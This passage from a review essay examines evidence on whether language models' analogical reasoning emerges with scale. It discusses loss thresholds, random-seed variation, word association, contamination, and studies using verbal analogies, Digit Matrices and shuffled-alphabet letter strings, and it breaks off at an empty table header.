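The results show the unpredictability in the usual definition of emergence, but not the sudden jump. Performance "gradually climbs" once loss falls below 2.2, yet a researcher who saw only the flat part of the curve would have no reason to expect a rise. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss, without requiring a jump.

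Their account also explains why the size at which an ability appears can vary. When models train on the same amount of text, larger ones reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text. Du and colleagues cite a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a result they attribute to more training tokens and better data filtering.

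Loss is a limited predictor of task performance. Its value depends on the training text and on how the model splits words into tokens, so 2.2 is not a universal threshold. In a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues, cited by Berti and colleagues, two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on later tasks after a change in the kind of data. The GPT-3 variant that OpenAI trained on code may be a similar case, since it scored near chance on the VAT after more training.

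Four-term analogies with common words probably belong with the eight tasks that improve from the start. OpenAI's smallest model already beat chance on SAT analogies, which are harder. The eight tasks also include WinoGrande, a two-choice test of what a word in a sentence refers to. Matching long stories is more likely to have a threshold. Researchers could test this by plotting the margin between the right and wrong stories against loss for many saved copies of a model, which would fill in the sizes missing from the existing results.

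Rare words might also introduce thresholds. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The threshold remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. If models learn vocabulary similarly, a model might suddenly become able to solve an analogy containing *sanctimonious* when it learns the word.

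### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Studies of model size usually train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they taught 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

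At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, and so did average accuracy. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

An invented example shows how this could affect the VAT. Suppose a successful model scores 85%, an unsuccessful one scores 50%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Average accuracy would rise from 54% to 61%, 71% and 82%. If researchers trained only one model per size, about 71% of such studies would show a single jump from 50% to 85%, and the size at which it appeared would depend largely on luck.

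Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and the groups remained. They also found a real minimum size. Highly successful models first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers, but most three-layer models still failed, so a study with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

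Their experiment with language models is closer to analogy tests, but its result is harder to interpret. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 versions of the smaller model split into a group that scored almost zero and another that scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All versions of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the models' loss.

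However, the low group failed because its models did not answer in the required format. The experiment therefore shows that learning to take a multiple-choice test can depend on luck, but it provides little evidence about whether reasoning ability does too. The VAT procedure does not require a model to answer with an option letter, although the model still has to interpret the colons in the analogies.

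*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in ordinary language models. It used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models did at 160 million parameters, and all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run.

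In these models, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies. Baherwani and colleagues count this as evidence against the mirage argument because probability is a continuous metric, but this is not quite enough, because a steady rise in log probability can also look like a jump in probability. If a token's log probability rose from −8 to −6, −4 and −2, its probability would go from 0.03% to 0.2%, 1.8% and 13.5%. Better evidence comes from small networks that they trained on artificial sequences of zeros and ones. The loss in these networks, which is already on a logarithmic scale, stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. They also experimented with attention patterns, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token. When they copied these patterns in Pythia models from just after the jump into the copy saved just before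 it, the ability appeared early, which a change in scoring could not have caused.

These jumps occurred during training, in small models on simple tasks, so they don't show that analogy appears suddenly as models get larger. They do undermine the claim that all jumps come from scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

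Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 language models and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that there is one size at which models generally acquire the abilities tested, but it can't rule out jumps in individual models. If each family jumps at a different size, or individual training runs jump at random sizes, combining thousands of models will still produce a smooth curve.

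None of the analogy results by size described so far includes several training runs of the same model. The jump in Tulu2's accuracy on 10-sentence stories, for example, comes from one base model at each size. Comparing the ten Pythia seeds would be an inexpensive first step. If their average VAT margins split into two groups at some sizes, luck would partly explain any jump. If all ten runs stayed close together and rose gradually, both a sudden threshold and a split between lucky and unlucky runs would become less likely, at least up to 410 million parameters.

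### Could in-context learning explain the jump?

Another explanation is that larger models are better at in-context learning, so they gain more from solved examples in a prompt. Berti and colleagues report that in 2023, Sheng Lu's team (not the Lu who helped make the VAT) tested models from four families, including GPT-3, on 22 tasks. Without solved examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one of which mainly required memory and the other knowledge of grammar. Lu's team concluded that in-context learning was essential to the supposedly emergent abilities.

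Berti and colleagues question whether this conclusion still holds for newer models, which do much better on reasoning tests. Their examples, such as OpenAI's o3, had extra training in reasoning, so their higher scores don't explain what caused the earlier jumps.

In the older GPT-3 results, even the smallest of OpenAI's models beat chance on the SAT analogy questions without any solved examples, so in-context learning from such examples can't explain the basic ability. It may explain why only the largest model clearly benefited from 20 examples.

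The VAT scores can't separate the basic ability from the benefit of examples, because GPT-3's prompt contained its answers to all the earlier items. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing performance with no examples, with examples and with instructions alone, and treating the prompt as part of what a study measures.

Attributing a jump to in-context learning also doesn't explain why in-context learning improved. The Pythia models learned to continue repeated sequences, which is a simple form of in-context learning, and individual models acquired this skill abruptly.

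In-context learning is also difficult to remove completely from an analogy. In *love : hate :: rich : ?*, the first pair works like a solved example because it shows the model what to do with *rich*. A prompt with several pairs of opposites before *rich* would be an ordinary few-shot test of naming antonyms. A model that infers the relation from one pair and applies it to a new word is learning from its prompt, and on a four-term analogy that is very close to what psychologists mean by relational mapping.

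## Whether word association can solve verbal analogies

A high score on verbal analogies is evidence of relational mapping only if the solver uses the relation between A and B. A model might instead choose the word that goes best with C, or with all the words shown. Larger models learn more about which words go together, so accuracy could rise with size even if no model compared the two pairs.

### What the VAT's foils rule out

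Lu and colleagues chose foils that make word association fail, such as *water* in *insect : bee :: fish : ?* In *build : house :: dig : ?*, the right answer is *hole* and the foil is *shovel*. Both are associated with *dig*, so *dig* alone gives little reason to prefer either. The first pair shows that the answer is *hole*, because building produces a house and digging produces a hole.

The antonym and synonym items further limit how well word association can do. A solver who always chose the opposite of C would get nearly all 20 antonym items right and nearly all 20 synonym items wrong. Even with a perfect score on the other 40 items, that solver would get about 60 out of 80, while GPT-3 got at least 68. But real associations don't always favor opposites. If *win* suggests *lose* and *cry* suggests *weep*, a solver using association would get both an antonym item and a synonym item right.

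The foils also control only for closeness to C. *Halibut* and *bee* are both animals and *water* is not, so a solver looking for something similar to *bee* would correctly pick *halibut* without working out that a bee is a kind of insect. Word frequency can favour one answer too.

### Controls that separate association from mapping

The most informative controls keep C and the two answers fixed and change only the first pair. The table gives invented probabilities for one item. A positive margin means the model chooses *poor*.

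| First pair | *poor* | *wealthy* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only *rich : ?* | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.9 |
| *love : hate* | 0.20 | 0.05 | +1.4 |
| *rob : steal* | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.7 |
| *cloud : spoon* | 0.09 | 0.04 | +0.8 |

This model already prefers *poor* without a first pair, so its right answer to the original item is weak evidence of mapping. Its choice reverses when the first pair is *rob : steal*, which is better evidence. If a test included both versions of every item, a solver that ignored the first pair would score exactly 50%. The unrelated pair *cloud : spoon* controls for the effect of simply adding two words.

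Reversing the first pair tests whether a model uses the direction of the relation. *Bee : insect :: fish : ?* calls for a broader category, such as *animal*, so the preference for *halibut* over *water* should weaken, unless the model chose *halibut* for its similarity to *bee*, in which case the preference should hardly change. Reversing *love : hate* should make no difference, because each word is the opposite of the other.

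No published study appears to have run these controls on the VAT, but researchers have tried some of them on other analogies.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, built a solver that uses nothing but association. Their problems give one pair of words and ask for another pair with the same relation. The solver ignored the first pair and chose the answer pair with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), based on how often words appear near each other in English Wikipedia:

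PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. On the SAT analogies, a PMI-based solver scored 23%, which is hard to distinguish from the 20% expected from guessing. OpenAI's smallest model scored 36% on the same questions when given no examples, so simple co-occurrence doesn't explain even that result. The solver did better on other sets of analogies.

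In a separate test, Ushio and colleagues hid one word of every answer pair from RoBERTa, which left it without a complete second pair to compare with the first:

| Test | Guessing | PMI only | RoBERTa, one answer word hidden | RoBERTa, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School analogies (Unit 2) | 24% | 33% | 37–38% | 58% |
| Google analogies | 25% | 57% | 56–61% | 94% |
| BATS | 25% | 43% | 55–64% | 78% |

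RoBERTa still scored well above guessing. Ushio and colleagues suggest that words in the right answer tend to be more similar to the words in the question. For *Paris : France*, for example, a solver could reject wrong answers such as *Rome : Oslo* by noticing only that the second word should be a country. A solver could use the same shortcut on the VAT's *halibut* item.

Older results with word vectors have a similar weakness. Petersen and colleagues describe studies in which vector arithmetic solved analogies less often when A, B and C were far apart in meaning. The method also often returned B or C unless researchers excluded the words in the question.

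### The Dutch children's study

Johnson and colleagues removed the first pair from verbal analogies in Dutch and compared eight models with children and adults. In one problem, tripping is to falling as picking up is to *clean*, *junk*, *mess*, *room* or *thrift store*. Each analogy had five answer options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. All five were associated with the third term, C (here, *picking up*). The 14,006 children, aged 7 to 12, had solved the 872 analogies online. The researchers dropped 17 faulty analogies and analysed the other 855. They also recruited 120 adults, each of whom solved 30 full analogies and 30 with only C.

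Six of the models chose from a list of options. The other two, RobBERT and XLM-V, are relatives of BERT, so the researchers put each option into the sentence and took the most probable one. They then gave each model only the C term and checked how well it had done with the full analogy on the items it now missed.

| Model | Full analogy | C only | Full analogy, items missed with C only | 12-year-olds on those items |
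|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 53% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 52% |

When given the full analogy, the top three models performed at about the level of adults, and the others at about the level of 12-year-olds. Johnson and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely heavily on association, though association doesn't fully explain their success.

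The C-only scores show only that association could have produced many of the right answers. The published figures imply that Claude, given the full analogy, solved about 90% of the items it could answer from C alone and 80% of the rest, so its accuracy was about 10 points lower without the help of association. Aya solved about 80% and 54%, so association seems to have helped it more. Some of each gap may also reflect harder words or less familiar relations in the items the model could not answer from C alone.

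Claude's score of 80% is strong evidence that it used the first pair. It had chosen a wrong option on all of those items when given C alone. If it had ignored A and B in the full analogies, it would mostly have repeated those mistakes and scored near zero, not 20%. This still doesn't prove that Claude mapped a relation, because A and B could have helped by suggesting a topic or a type of word. Giving the models an unrelated first pair would have tested this, but Johnson and colleagues didn't do that.

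Younger children struggled when association didn't help. On the items that the top three models had missed when given only C, 7-year-olds scored between 10% and 15%, which is below chance. This fits earlier research cited by Johnson and colleagues, in which children up to about eight looked first at C and sometimes ignored A and B.

Children and seven of the models did worse when a wrong option was closer in meaning to C than the right answer was, but Claude did not. For GPT-4o, the effect was no longer significant on the items it had missed when given only C. The result for Gemini is unreliable because its test statistic of over 1,000 is implausibly large for a few hundred items, which suggests that the statistical model did not fit properly.

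Claude beat XLM-V by 27 points on the full analogies and by 32 points with C alone, so raw accuracy could rise with scale entirely because models get better at guessing from C. But on the items that each model had missed with C alone, Claude still led by 29 points. The developers of the strongest models haven't published the models' sizes, so these results don't show what size contributes. A study that varied model size would need to report both the C-only score and the score on the remaining items.

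### Removing or replacing the first pair

The models also solve analogies that pass stricter filtering. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) generated 50,000 analogies from a database of facts, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to George Orwell". They tested Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Gemma (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion), which had to produce the answer themselves. For each model, they discarded analogies that depended on facts it didn't know, and those it could solve when given only the last part (here, "1984 is to") or when the second term (here, "Jane Austen") was removed. Each model solved enough of the remaining analogies to provide a sample of 500.

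The models needed the first pair to solve these analogies, but they may have needed only part of the information in it. *Jane Austen* shows that the answer should be a person, and George Orwell is the person most associated with *1984*. A better item would be *Persuasion : Jane Austen :: Psycho : ?* The author of *Psycho* is Robert Bloch, but many people would think first of Alfred Hitchcock, who directed the film.

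Lee and colleagues also took analogies that the models had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one that had the same relation and had led to correct answers elsewhere. This corrected between 32% and 38% of the errors, depending on the model. A model that relied only on C would not have changed its answers, so the first pair matters. But a solver who had fully grasped "author of" from one book and its author shouldn't need a different example. The models seem to use the relation but depend on how clearly the first pair expresses it.

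### Where irrelevant words separate models from people

Association between an analogy's third term and its answer helps little when the answer is a string of symbols. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave such problems to seven models and 194 people, mostly Brown University undergraduates. In one problem, *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, and the solver must work out that *oval* goes with c c. Each person solved four problems of one type and saw the right answer after each. The models received the earlier problems and answers in their prompts.

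On this basic version, the scores of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-3 gave the expected answer half the time, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon about 10% of the time, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia never. These models differ in much more than size. Still, the results cast doubt on whether GPT-3's human-level scores in the UCLA study extend to harder analogies.

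The basic version also has a shortcut, because c c is the obvious continuation of C C C, c c c and C C, whatever the words mean. When Musker and colleagues removed the words, GPT-4 and people still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%. So success on the basic version doesn't show that a solver related the words to one another.

A harder version removed this shortcut. It paired *pants* with H # H, *glove* with X # X, *torso* with V, *foot* with Z, *head* with M and *shirt* with V # V, and left a blank after *hat*. The solver has to connect *hat* with *head* and apply the pattern from *torso* and *shirt*, which gives M # M. People and Claude 3 were right about 70% of the time, and GPT-4 and Llama about 35%. Association may help a solver connect *hat* with *head*, but it can't turn M into M # M.

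Claude 3 also did not differ significantly from people on any of four types of problem that depend on the properties of each word. In one type, the kind of symbol shows whether an animal is a mammal, and the number of symbols gives its number of legs, so *horse* goes with four asterisks and *ant* with six exclamation marks. GPT-4 beat people on one type, in which the symbols showed two properties such as a relative's sex and generation, scoring about 70% to their 40%. It scored between 20% and 30% when it had to produce a particular number of symbols, which Musker and colleagues attribute mainly to poor counting.

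Other changes separated even the best models from people:

| Change to the basic version | People | GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in a different order | Little change | All significantly worse |
| One irrelevant row added | About 25 points worse | About 25 points worse |
| All words replaced with unrelated ones | About 15 points worse | GPT-4 and Claude 3 about 40 to 60 points worse, Llama also well below people |

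An extra row such as *pillow*, with the string A P, distracted people and models equally. When the words were unrelated, such as *banana*, *fireplace*, *bean* and *plug*, people largely ignored them and continued the pattern of symbols. GPT-4 and Claude 3 often failed with these words, although they could continue the pattern when there were no words.

The models seem to give weight to what words mean even when the meanings are useless. This differs from choosing the strongest associate of C, though it might also make a tempting foil harder for them to reject. The human result is less certain than the others because only 14 people received the versions with unrelated words. Misleading words also lowered people's scores. When only the last word was unrelated, as when *lime* replaced *oval*, they scored about 50 points lower than on the version with no words.

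### Do models know the relation in the analogies they solve?

A solver who maps the relation in an analogy should usually be able to recognise that relation. In *Beneath Surface Similarity* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this with 700 problems from *E-KAR* (2022), a collection of difficult analogies with written explanations, based on China's civil service exams. They showed models a completed analogy and asked them to choose its relation from four options. For *riverbank : bridge :: floor : stairs*, the correct option was *linked by*, and the others were *separate*, *link* and *adjacent*.

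With one solved example in its prompt, GPT-4 got 60% of the analogies and 79% of the relations right. Of the problems it got right on at least one of these two tests, it got 65% right on both, compared with 99% for people. Yuan and colleagues conclude that word analogies don't adequately measure humanlike analogical reasoning.

One might take this to mean that models often solve an analogy without knowing its relation, but the figures suggest otherwise. Let a be the share of analogies solved, r the share of relations identified and v the overlap. If both scores refer to the same problems, the share right on both tests is

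v(a + r) / (1 + v) = 0.65 × (0.60 + 0.79) / 1.65 ≈ 0.55

GPT-4 identified the relation in about 91% of the analogies it solved and about 60% of those it missed. The overlap between solving an analogy and identifying its relation is low mainly because GPT-4 often identified the relation in analogies it had failed to solve.

The 99% overlap for humans is also doubtful. Yuan and colleagues report that people solved 78% of the analogies and identified 86% of the relations. Even if people had identified the relation in every analogy they solved, the overlap could be at most 90%. The two accuracies came from different people, so the overlap must come from some other calculation.

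Recognising a relation in a completed analogy is easier than finding it in the first pair, so GPT-4's score of 91% doesn't prove that it used the relation to reach its answer. But these results don't support the claim that models usually solve analogies without being able to identify the relation.

### People use association too

Reliance on association doesn't by itself make a model unlike people. The adults in the Dutch study got 57% of the items right from the C term alone, almost as many as the best models. The items that adults and models could solve this way overlapped by 49% to 71%, depending on the model.

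Association also predicts the answers people give when they have no options to choose from. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared people with six recent models on 846 open-ended analogies. They ranked about 2.2 million words by closeness to C, and separately by how well each completed the relation in the parallelogram model. The top 0.1% of words by closeness to C included 84% of people's answers and 89% of the models', compared with 78% and 86% for the top 0.1% by relation.

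Closeness to C was a slightly better predictor for both, but 0.1% of that vocabulary is still about 2,200 words, and a good answer is often close to C anyway. *Queen* is close to *king* and also completes *man : woman :: king : ?* When Liu and colleagues asked people to rate the answers, the models' advantage was larger where their answers fitted the relation better or used rarer words, and slightly smaller where their answers were closer to C. Association can therefore help produce candidate answers even if the relation determines which is best.

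Since people and models both use association, matching accuracy is weak evidence of how either reaches an answer. Errors can be better evidence, particularly when an item has several wrong options. Johnson and colleagues took the items each model got wrong and compared its choice with the wrong option that most children had picked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed far more with one another than with children, especially when they shared a type of architecture. GPT-4o and Gemini made errors somewhat like those of adults, but that comparison rests on only about four adults per item.

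The disagreement between models and children is evidence against a shared process, but it doesn't rule out association. A child and a model could both choose the strongest associate of *chicken* and still give different answers, because they learned the word from very different experience. Similar errors wouldn't necessarily mean a shared process, since one badly chosen option could attract solvers who use different strategies.

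The VAT offers even less information of this kind because each item has only one wrong answer, so any two solvers who miss the same item make the same error. Researchers could compare only which items each solver misses, but a person might miss a loose item such as *hear : ear :: wear : clothes* because they are looking for an exact relation, while a model might miss it because it is following association.

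## Whether models solve analogies made of unfamiliar material

A model can also get an analogy right because its training data contained the problem and its answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it becomes more likely as a test gets older and people copy it to more places.

### Can the VAT still test a new model?

The VAT was already in a downloadable archive from Ichien and colleagues when Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3, but they found no sign that it had memorized the items. They also asked it to finish incomplete stories from their story test and to give examples of letter-string problems, and again found no sign of memorization. Checks like these can detect some familiarity. GPT-3 correctly named the year and journal of a well-known 1980 study of analogy whose stories Webb and colleagues used, although they found no evidence that it had memorized the analogy itself.

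A model could also benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it. In *Response*, a critique first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) also think that asking a model about a test is weak evidence, because its answers are ambiguous. When they asked ChatGPT for a letter-string problem, it gave examples. They acknowledge this is only circumstantial evidence about GPT-3, because ChatGPT had more training data.

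The risk that a model saw the VAT in training is greater for later models. Webb and colleagues put the test in a public GitHub repository, along with their other new problems and the human data. This can't have affected their GPT-3 results, but developers train models on public code, and OpenAI had already used code from GitHub to train one variant of GPT-3. The article also prints one VAT item of each type, always with the right answer first.

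If a model released in 2026 got all 80 items right, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had solved them or remembered them. To find out, researchers would need to test it on new items with the same four relations and equally tempting foils. If it did as well on those, memory would explain little of its score on the old items.

New test items made from common words would still contain familiar word pairs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* leaves out word analogies on the grounds that language models solve them easily, probably because of how the models represent words. The debate about unfamiliar material has therefore centred on numbers and letters, where researchers can change the content while keeping the relation.

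### Digit Matrices

Webb and colleagues invented the Digit Matrices for their study, so GPT-3 could not have seen the problems before. Each is a text version of a Raven's-style puzzle, a grid of three rows and three columns with the last cell missing. Here is an invented example with two digits in each cell:

| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 9 2 | 6 5 | 4 8 |
| 8 5 | 5 8 | 3 2 |
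| 7 8 | 4 2 | ? |

The first digit in each cell goes down by one from row to row. The right column has 4 and then 3, so the missing cell starts with 2. The second digits are always 2, 5 and 8, in a different order in each row. The last row already has 8 and 2, so the missing second digit is 5 and the answer is *2 5*.

Other problems repeat a digit along a row or column, combine up to three such rules, or use logic, such as when one column contains every digit found in the other two. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 the grid as lines of text ending with an opening bracket, with no instructions or solved examples. The model had to write the missing cell.

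GPT-3 did better than 40 UCLA students did on average. Its odds of a right answer were 1.88 times theirs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.21 to 2.91. If the students had got 70% right, this would put GPT-3 at about 81%, with an interval from 74% to 87%. The best student answered every problem correctly.

Webb and colleagues also argue that the same problems were hard for GPT-3 and for people. Across 32 types of problem, GPT-3's accuracy correlated fairly weakly with the students', at 0.39. The same features made problems harder for both, but often by very different amounts. In the logic problems, scrambling the order of the digits within cells multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. If both had solved 90% of the ordered versions, the students would have solved 82% of the scrambled ones and GPT-3 35%. GPT-3 seems to have relied on the order of the digits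 much more than the students did.

The results also hold for a model not made by OpenAI. De Varda and colleagues ran a replication with Mixtral-8x7B and confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the reported effects.

In *Evaluating the Robustness*, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then made two changes to the matrices, one to the content and one to the layout. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also recruited 301 people online.

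| Solver | Original | Symbols instead of digits | Blank in a random cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected performance. This is good evidence that the models had picked up rules that don't depend on particular digits. The comparison is not exact, because the symbol version had to leave out the problems in which digits increase or decrease, which were among the harder ones.

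Both models scored about 33 points lower when the blank was moved, while people did no worse. GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions, so it could at least parse the format. In the original version, the blank comes last, and a model can answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. With the blank in the middle, the same rules apply, but the answer no longer comes next in the sequence. This may be why the models did worse. If so, their success on the original matrices depended partly on the blank coming last, even though the problems were new.

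### Letter strings

The second set built for the UCLA study uses letter-string problems, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s to study how people make analogies. One string changes into another, and the solver changes a new string in the same way:

p q r s → p q r t

c c d d e e f f → ?

In the first line, the last letter changes to the next letter of the alphabet. Applied literally, that rule gives *c c d d e e f g*. The intended answer is *c c d d e e g g*, which treats each pair of letters as one unit and changes the last pair. Psychologists call this re-representation, because the solver has to see the string differently before the two cases match. Webb and colleagues call each difference between the two strings a generalization, and their problems had zero to three of them.

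A problem like this has no single correct answer. Webb and colleagues decided which answers to count as correct, and later studies mostly followed them so that the scores would be comparable.

GPT-3 again did better on average than the students, 57 UCLA undergraduates who each solved 28 problems. Its odds of giving the expected answer were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). Most of the advantage came from problems with no generalizations, and both did worse on problems with more generalizations. GPT-3 also did well when the second string consisted of words. For example, if *a b c* changes to *a b d*, then *cold cool warm* should change to *cold cool hot*. Webb and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 had an abstract notion of what comes next, which it could apply outside the alphabet.

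These scores depended partly on opening the prompt with "Let's try to complete the pattern:" and on putting the strings in brackets rather than in an ordinary sentence. GPT-3 did worse with other wording, but the same problems still tended to be hard for it. Its modest lead over students is less impressive if it depends on a phrase unrelated to the analogy.

The individual problems were new, but web pages had discussed letter-string analogies for years, and almost any large collection of text contains the alphabet in its usual order many times. A model could therefore have learned that *m* follows *l* without being able to apply the idea of "the next letter" to an alphabet in an unfamiliar order.

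### Shuffling the alphabet

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed testing whether a model's skills are general by changing an assumption that people normally leave unstated in a familiar task. People usually assume that addition is in base 10, for example, but a "counterfactual" version of the task might use base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in either base, while one that has learned procedures specific to base 10 should do worse in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models beat random guessing on most of the counterfactual tasks but did worse than on the originals, which suggests that their skills were only partly general.

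Hodel and West applied the idea to letter strings. They gave GPT-3 an alphabet in random order. It begins *x y l k w b f z*, and the next seven letters are *t n j r q a h*.

They also increased the interval, the number of steps between letters, from one to two. In their version, *x y l k* changes to *x y l b*, because *b* comes two places after *k*. The solver must then change *t n j r* to *t n j a*.

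GPT-3 gave the expected answer less than 10% of the time on four of the six types of problem. It did much better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, neither of which requires finding a letter that is not already in the string. The 121 University of Washington students who took the same test did about as well as they had on the ordinary alphabet.

Hodel and West conclude that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training data. But their main comparison changes both the alphabet and the interval, and GPT-3 also got worse on most problem types when they kept the normal alphabet and increased only the interval. An unfamiliar alphabet therefore can't be the whole explanation for the drop in accuracy. Their check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet was also lenient, since they considered it enough that GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on most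 problem types when the interval was one.

They also argue that scoring above or below people is no evidence either way about whether a model can reason without training on the task, because adults would probably beat children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. They used the students only to confirm that the altered problems were fair.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They kept the interval at one and moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made two alphabets out of symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people gave the expected answer 75.3% of the time, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level however much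 the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell further with symbols.

Lewis and Mitchell had a better check of whether the models understood the altered alphabets. They showed a model the new order and asked which letter came after or before a given one. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly between 76% and 85% of the time. GPT-4 failed more than half of the analogies even though it could almost always name a neighbouring letter.

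People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, someone might change *i j k l* to *i j k e*, reasoning that the last letter always becomes *e*. That rule fits the example, though it doesn't give the expected answer. About 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

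Their claim that people cope with unfamiliar alphabets holds mainly for the simplest problems. *Evaluating the Robustness* added generalizations like the doubled letters above and tested more people:

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

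Adding one generalization cut people's accuracy by more than half. The gap between people and GPT-4 shrank from 30 points to less than 7 on the hardest problems. GPT-3's 33.3% overstates its relative performance because it excludes the symbol alphabets, which the other figures in that row include. At the harder levels, both people and models had low accuracy on every alphabet, so changing the alphabet could not lower it much further.

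*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that both children and adults easily carried over what they knew about letter-string problems to unfamiliar domains, while the language models tested did not.

### Is counting the obstacle?

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) accept that GPT-4 does badly on the shuffled alphabet but dispute the reason. They argue that these problems require working out each letter's position in the new order, and language models are known to be bad at counting. A model might therefore understand the analogy but fail because it miscounts.

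They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and the solver has to change *k w b f* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet. There, *q a h v* are letters 13, 14, 15 and 16, and *m* is letter 18, so the last letter has moved two places. The last letter of *k w b f* is letter 7, and moving it two places gives letter 9, *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*.

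GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems on its own. With code, it did about as well as people recruited online, with no statistically significant difference. When Webb and colleagues told the same system not to use code, accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Reasoning in words before answering helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did much worse than both people and the version with code.

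Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing among those distances. They see this as further evidence that counting is the problem.

This result can also support the other side. When Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4, it could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet almost every time, but it couldn't say how two letters were related. Inferring the relation between two given things is the first half of solving an analogy, so it's debatable whether this failure is a side issue. Some counting is hard to avoid when the interval is two, but when it is one, the solver only has to notice that the new letter comes right after the old one.

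The average score with code also conceals large differences between the types of problem. A preprint of the reply under the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), lists the errors in an early run with ten problems of each type at each interval. The number of right answers follows from those lists:

| Type of problem | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
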